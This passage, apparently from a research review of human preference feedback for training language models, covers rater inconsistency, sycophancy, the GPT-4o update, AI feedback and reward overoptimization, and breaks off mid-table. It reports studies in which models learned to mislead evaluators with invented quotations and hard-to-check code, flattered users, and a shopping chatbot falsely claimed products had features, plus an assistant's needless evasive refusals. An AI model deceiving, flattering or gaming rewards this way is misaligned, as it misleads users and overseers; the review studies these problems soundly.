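Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, almost three times the overall rate. Both figures could be correct, because raters with more pairs have more influence on the overall rate but not on the median. Suppose one rater has 80 pairs, 8 of them inconsistent, and four other raters have 5 pairs each, 3 of them inconsistent. Then 20 of the 100 pairs are inconsistent, but the median rater's rate is 60%.

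In PRISM, however, the two figures probably describe different sets of pairs. When the team checked its results at the same similarity threshold, it counted 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and found 54.9% of them inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. Each opening prompt in PRISM received up to four answers, which makes up to six pairs per conversation and about 48,000 in total, so most of the 43,933 pairs probably consist of different answers to the same prompt. If so, the median mainly shows that people could tell the answers apart and is poor evidence that the typical rater is inconsistent.

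### The effect of wording in PluriHarms

The 673 PluriHarms judgments involve only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered the two prompts equivalent in three pairs and one prompt more harmful than the other in four. The 35.7% rate therefore includes some differences that raters were right to make.

The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

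| Equivalent pair | Average harm scores | Judgments more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The most striking result came from the two versions of the reactor prompt, which one person scored 100 and 0. But raters as a group also found the version that asks how to maximise power output 14.9 points less harmful than the one that asks how to raise reactivity rapidly and ignore the alarms. Raters may have reacted to superficial wording, or they may have noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers dismissed.

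The app prompts are better evidence of unsteady judgment. Their averages were almost equal, so the large individual gaps must have gone in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

For the other four pairs, 7.9% of judgments put the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. In one case, a rater gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. One researcher alone decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent checks would strengthen the results. They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of equivalent prompts, and two participants (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart.

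### Consistency and strictness

The team next tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. To give each PluriHarms rater a score for inconsistency, it had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. It then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

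A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across the whole dataset. Most raters averaged below 1. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was -0.65.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated a typical labelling project, in which five raters vote on whether each prompt is harmful. Excluding the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes the labels more lenient, rather than just adding random noise.

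However, the ratio measures how similarly a person scores *different* prompts on one theme, not whether they give the same prompt the same score twice. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. A strict rater who scores all five at 100 has a variance of zero and looks perfectly consistent. A rater who gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 looks inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores a week later.

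People who rate nearly everything as very harmful therefore tend to look consistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Dividing by the rater's own spread of scores removes some of this effect. Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 gains no advantage, because their random sets also have low variance. But someone who gives 100 to anything harmful and 0 to anything harmless will still have a very low ratio.

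The ratio also varied more between themes than between raters, as we would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts. Raters' age, income, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

Some verdicts may have changed just because fewer raters voted. The majority changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The team didn't test a randomly chosen half, which would probably have changed some close verdicts too. Filtering would also move the average score by less than 13.2 points. That is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one of them would move the overall average by only about half as much.

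### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why raters are inconsistent, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the prompt. The wording results support this argument better than the PRISM cases do, since the link between inconsistency and content in PRISM comes partly from how the researchers coded it.

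The team argues that averaging over many raters removes only errors that have no consistent direction. A better statistical model, even if it could absorb the rest, wouldn't show a developer what to do, because each problem needs a different remedy. Developers should leave non-attitudes out of training, make the task clearer to reduce measurement artifacts, and ask better questions when preferences are constructed.

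The cost of repeating ratings, another possible objection from developers, would be small. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. If 10,000 ratings cost 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. This is their most practical proposal, and it would be useful even if their estimates of inconsistency are wrong.

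They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect finished models. They also haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) included a small retest of the kind PRISM lacks. The study examined whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, along with personal details and recent events. For each query, the same model wrote one answer with access to these memories and one without. Participants then said which answer they would rather receive and by how much, or that the two were about the same.

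Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people knew what they had wanted when they wrote the query, yet they didn't repeat about a third of their choices. With only ten people and 75 judgments, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers had also selected pairs in which the memories substantially changed the answer, so the result may not apply to ordinary pairs.

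Because slight preferences seemed unreliable, the team developed and tested its reward model only on strong ones. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a retest compares two choices that can both vary. Suppose people pick their usual favourite 85% of the time. They will repeat their choice about 74% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), but a model that always predicts their usual favourite will be right 85% of the time. If people instead have firm preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the model can't beat the retest rate. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 74% and 85%, assuming the retest rate is right.

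Participants in the main study showed no clear preference for personalised answers. When the model had ordinary instructions about using memories, they preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

People's general wishes may be more stable than their judgments of particular answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. 92.0% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test than a retest, since people could approve their own words instead of producing them again. When they had the chance to edit the statement, 46.8% did, though most changes were small.

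### Contradictions between scores and comparisons

The returning PRISM participants also judged the same conversations in several ways. They chatted with four models at once, then ranked them and scored each conversation on a slider. They ranked their highest-scoring model first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, and they offered the most for their highest-scoring model 72.3% of the time.

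Each person gave these judgments in the same session about the same conversations, so differences between people can't explain the mismatches. Some mismatches may be near-ties, since two of the four models were versions of the same system with almost the same training, and their average scores were 1.5 points apart. HelpSteer2's annotators were more consistent, but they compared the answers just after scoring them.

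Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found a much larger mismatch in an earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, comparisons of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the comparison.

| Result for 500 pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Both methods picked the same winner | 27.3% |
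| Both methods gave a tie | 13.3% |
| The scores tied but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| The comparison tied but the scores had a winner | 17.5% |
| The methods picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs. They would agree on about 33% by chance, given how often each method led to each result, so the unweighted kappa is only 0.11. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, and the number of ties partly depends on how finely each method separates answers. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

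These figures include some ordinary disagreements between raters, so they don't show how often individuals contradict themselves. Bansal and colleagues collected the scores and comparisons independently, and in the examples they discuss, different people did each task. In one example, the people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who scored the answers marked the denser one down heavily.

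Whether people scored answers or compared them also affected which reward model looked better. The team trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5. Each then picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model, and people judged the selected answers against those of a stronger OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. That advantage disappeared when people scored the answers instead, with gains of 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

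## Does a higher rating mean a truer or more useful answer?

Raters can agree, and repeat their own judgments, while preferring a false or harmful answer. They may be unable to spot an error, or may like an answer because it agrees with them. They may also have to judge advice before anyone knows whether it works.

### Errors that raters miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments with known correct answers, before and after RLHF. One task used reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

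The team trained small models with three different rewards. For the reading questions, it trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was close to what people did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

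Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged the models' work without knowing which version had produced it. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
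|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers people judged correct, rose in all three cases, while the share that were actually correct barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

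After RLHF, the reading model got better at inventing evidence. In one answer, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of them. The programs also became harder to read. One program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program written for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

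Time pressure may explain part of the result, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers, so laziness doesn't explain it.

The main challenge to this study is about how the team trained its models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The model in training was given only the start of each passage. In a GPT-4o check, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. On the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

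They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy was still close to chance. They reran only this one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They say shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document.

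The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the findings about people less. The evaluators had the full passage and still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers once the arguments had become persuasive.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this happened because the model had learned to pick the right answer but not to argue for it. A developer who relied on these ratings would have seen little or none of the gain in accuracy.

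### Checking facts with and without AI

Raters also miss errors that training hasn't made harder to spot. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in confident answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people check single sentences. They asked 475 online participants to research whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate.

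Individual raters' judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. The human figures may slightly understate people's ability, because the researchers counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. The correct labels also came from human raters, though more careful ones.

Participants took almost two and a half minutes to check each sentence. At that pace, checking a ten-sentence answer would take about 24 minutes, and a preference rater compares at least two answers.

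People still did better than the AI checker on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The team measured confidence by running the checker 50 times on each sentence and calculating the share of matching verdicts. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

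The researchers also gave participants help from the AI checker. When participants saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence worked better on the hardest sentences and brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But as participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict began to make them less accurate.

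### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is when a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human preferences encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a regression to predict from these comparisons which answer the crowdworker had chosen.

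The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

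In a separate test, people chose between an answer that corrected a user's false belief and a well-written one that confirmed it. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but not reliably.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader's verdicts matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

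| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred agreement much more strongly when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, rewarded agreement most when people were wrong about a moral or personal matter. They were judging answers to their own prompts, so they may have been voting for the model that agreed with them.

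The overall gaps look small partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice, most of them from PRISM. Preferred answers were more emotionally validating and used less direct language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) criticises this way of measuring sycophancy because it counts warmth as a fault, even though an answer can acknowledge someone's feelings and still tell them they are wrong.

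It is also uncertain how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from preference data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy at each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

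This suggests that human preferences matter less than many researchers had assumed, at least for these models. But the example answers may themselves reflect people's preference for agreement, particularly if some came from models already trained on human preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version's answers flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

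OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably made the shift larger.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not report the effect of the thumbs data alone, so we can't tell how much of the change the thumbs data caused.

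The episode is better evidence about testing. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Users seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

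In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. Chandna and colleagues distinguish users' reactions from paid annotators' ratings. They accept that training on users' reactions has produced misleading models in practice, but doubt that we can learn much about annotators from Wen and colleagues' results. An annotator judging a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery.

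### Advice and its consequences

A rating given at the end of a conversation can't reflect what happens afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of advice with its immediate effect on their plans. They ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

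Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic adviser more, and were more willing to use it again. But its advice made them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

| Effect of sycophantic advice | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
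| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | -28% | -21% | -10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, although Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford (2026) that users know models can be flattering. Telling participants the advice came from an AI lowered their ratings of it but did not significantly weaken its effect.

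The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of being told they behaved badly. In the live chat, the researchers also had no independent account of the conflict. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, but the critical chatbot would have found fault with them anyway. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged them.

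Cheng and colleagues measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, so they can't say whether any friendships suffered. Most preference datasets have the same limitation, because a rater can't know whether a budget will work or a program will fail next month. To address this, *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after simulating the consequences.

### What ratings get right

RLHF became standard because people liked the results. Sharma and colleagues cite early work at OpenAI and Anthropic in which human evaluators judged that it improved answers. This is some evidence that the answers were better, since people can usually judge reasonably well whether they got what they asked for. But it is partly circular, because the evaluation relies on the same kind of judgment as the training.

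Chandna and colleagues' rerun provides less circular evidence. Their reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, without being given the correct answers to the reading questions. Training another model against it still raised accuracy by 23 points once both models could see the whole passage. The reward model had evidently learned something from the votes that helped it favour correct answers, although its underlying language model must also have contributed some reading ability.

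People are also good at spotting obvious faults. Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected about 70% of the incorrect programs the model wrote before RLHF. They easily caught programs that failed the first simple test and arguments that switched from defending one answer to defending the other. OpenAI likewise notes that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong.

More raters can correct some individual mistakes, as the majority verdicts in Jain and colleagues' study did, but they can't correct mistakes that most raters share. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, one evaluator's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with another's but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Using the same formula for measurement error as for HelpSteer2, we can estimate the correlation with correctness for the average of a very large number of such evaluators:

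$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.63}} \approx 0.62$$

If evaluators' errors were unrelated, this figure would be close to 1. Hiring more people who have the same ten minutes and test in the same ways would therefore leave many of the errors in place.

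## Why do researchers use simulated feedback?

Simulated feedback is a judgment that a model or a formula produces in place of a person's. Cost is the best-known reason for using it, but researchers also use it to apply a standard that raters don't follow, to run experiments in which they know the right answer, or to study harm without causing any.

| What researchers simulate | What it replaces | Main reason |
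|---|---|---|
| A human rater | An annotator's choice or score | It costs less and can judge new answers |
| A judge applying written principles | Annotators' own idea of a good answer | Developers can state the standard and change it |
| A "gold" reward model | The truth about which answers are better | Researchers can look up the true quality of any answer |
| A user with a situation and goals | A person who acts on what the model tells them | Researchers can follow the consequences without exposing anyone to them |

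Each kind of simulated feedback has to meet a different standard. A simulated rater has to agree with the people it imitates, while a judge that applies written principles may be designed to disagree with them. A gold reward model doesn't have to match anyone closely, because the experiment defines its scores as the truth. A simulated user has to behave enough like a real one for the experiment's conclusion to apply to real users.

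### Cheaper judgments of newer answers

A simulated rater can judge new answers from a model, while public ratings cover only the answers that people saw when the data was collected. Wang and colleagues gave this limit of public ratings as a reason for building HelpSteer2, saying that by 2024 HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and the first HelpSteer had become less relevant for training the best models.

Ratings can become outdated even within one training run. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, but training changes how the language model writes, so its answers become less and less like those the reward model learned from. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) call this "staleness" in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The HH-RLHF team kept its reward model up to date by collecting new human judgments every week, but this is slow and expensive.

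Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether AI labels could replace human ones. They had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, choose the better answer in each pair from existing human preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so PaLM 2 L judged every pair in both orders and the team averaged the results. They then trained one reward model on the AI's choices and another on the original human choices, used each to train a small language model, and asked people to compare the two models' outputs.

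| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

People liked answers from models trained with AI feedback and with human feedback about equally. On prompts that invited harmful answers, they judged 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% before either kind of training. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

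At least for dialogue, matching the effect of the human labels was easier than matching careful experts would be, because HH-RLHF's crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. Lee and colleagues also report that PaLM 2 L agreed with 78% of human choices between summaries, slightly above the 73–77% agreement between two people. But they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which probably raised the figure. The model's best agreement rates on helpful and harmless dialogue were 69.1% and 72.1%.

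The team also tried training without a reward model. Instead, a language model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. If it was 60% likely to give a 7 and 40% likely to give an 8, the answer got 7.4. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained the usual way with a rater of the same size. This method avoids staleness because the rater doesn't depend on the starting model's answers.

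UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 scored in the same year, also helped predict human choices. A reward model trained only on it picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time on average, and beat comparable open reward models by over six points. Cui and colleagues got better results from GPT-4's detailed scores than from its overall scores. They suggest this was partly because GPT-4 gave the detailed scores to four answers at once, which kept the scoring consistent.

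*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. How much this matters depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how training amplifies the difference. Researchers check the match by comparing model judges' preferences with people's.

### Written principles

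Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments partly because they wanted different judgments. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so simulated feedback that perfectly matched theirs would have taught the next model to be evasive too.

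The team instead wrote roughly ten principles, which it called a constitution, and used them in two stages. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful prompt, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. For example, the model first told a user which app would get them into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised this as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, and rewrote the answer to advise against it and explain why. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, the team trained a model on the final answers.

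In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices for harmlessness and on human judgments for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful earlier ones. They had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the evaluation used the same standard as the training. Their ratings show that the principles changed the model as intended, but are weaker evidence that people would have chosen that standard themselves.

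Written principles also make it cheaper to change the criteria for labeling. If a developer decides that refusals should always come with an explanation, it can edit a sentence and generate new labels. With human raters, it would have to rewrite the guidelines, retrain them and collect the judgments again.

### Preference labels in recent open models

Developers first used AI feedback mostly to choose between two answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they now also use AI judges with rubrics to provide rewards on tasks that have no checkable answer.

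The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training recipes in full, so they show in detail where the labels come from. Its Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models learn from preferences through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, break down the data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3:

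| Pairs | How the preferred answer was chosen |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | The larger model's answer (Qwen3-32B) always beats the smaller one's (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| 125,000 | GPT-4.1 judges answers from a pool of 23 open models |
| 10,000 | Synthetic conversations with several turns |

The pairs in the top row come from delta learning, a method in which neither a person nor a model compares the answers. It assumes that the larger model usually writes the better answer and that a language model can learn from the difference even if neither answer is excellent.

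Olmo 3 then goes through reinforcement learning, in which rules check the answers to maths problems, tests check programs, and simple functions check whether an answer followed instructions such as a word limit (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For open-ended chat, Qwen3-32B scores each answer from 0 to 1. Chat accounts for about 20% of the prompts in this stage for the version that reasons at length and 29% for the ordinary version, though some chat prompts come with a reference answer.

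None of these steps uses human ratings of individual answers, though people chose the prompts, judges and filters, and the team tried out versions of the model by hand. However, both recipes come from one laboratory, the Allen Institute, which doesn't have the human feedback that companies with hundreds of millions of users have.

### Experiments with a known truth

Overoptimization happens when further training against a reward model keeps raising a language model's score while its answers get worse. Measuring it requires reliable judgments of many answers at many points in training, which would be very expensive to collect from people.

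Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating one reward model's scores as the truth. They used the reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and called it the gold reward model. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then optimized answers against a proxy, as a developer would, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

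They did this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged but has it write $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

To compare different amounts of optimization, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, using natural logarithms. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

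$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score relative to the starting model's average, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimization improves answers at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce quality later. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Suppose that for best-of-$n$ sampling $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold score $R$ peaks at 1 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers raises the KL divergence to 10 and lowers $R$ to 0.66. The proxy score would be higher in the second case, so a developer who could see only that score would keep increasing $n$.

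Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-$n$ formula from values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

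Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out how much data a given amount of optimization needs. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts from LMArena. They derived an upper limit on the improvement in gold score:

$$\text{improvement} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

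Here $K$ is the KL divergence a developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in quality, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula comes from the simple problem of picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve using only comparisons between them. More draws help, but each additional draw helps less.

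The smaller of $K$ and $\log(pM)$ sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, optimizing harder can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. Collecting more data raises it only slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the data limit by about 12%. Curves of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the team's experiments, including those with noisy labels.

These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is only one of the gaps in RLHF. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also differ from what people really want, and their setup can't detect this. The gold model is InstructGPT's reward model, which was trained on rankings by human contractors. If confident mistakes misled those contractors, the gold model may give such mistakes high scores, and an increase in them would count as an improvement in the experiment.

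### Consequences that ratings don't record

Most ratings come too early to show whether advice worked, so *RLHS* collects them after a simulated outcome. In its main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three to choose from. A shopping chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. After talking to the chatbot, the customer bought one of the products or none, and then judged the service. The customer gave this feedback straight after the decision in one version, and in the other only after finding out whether the product had the feature.

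The researchers could also calculate how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored -1. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

When the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while this measure of real benefit fell. The chatbot learned to tell customers that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. When it trained on hindsight feedback instead, both rose. The researchers argue that the method can work even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong. A chatbot can influence what a customer expects from a product, but it gains nothing from this if the outcome shown to the customer doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

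The team then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, who received a shopping requirement and went through the same steps.

| Average result with real participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
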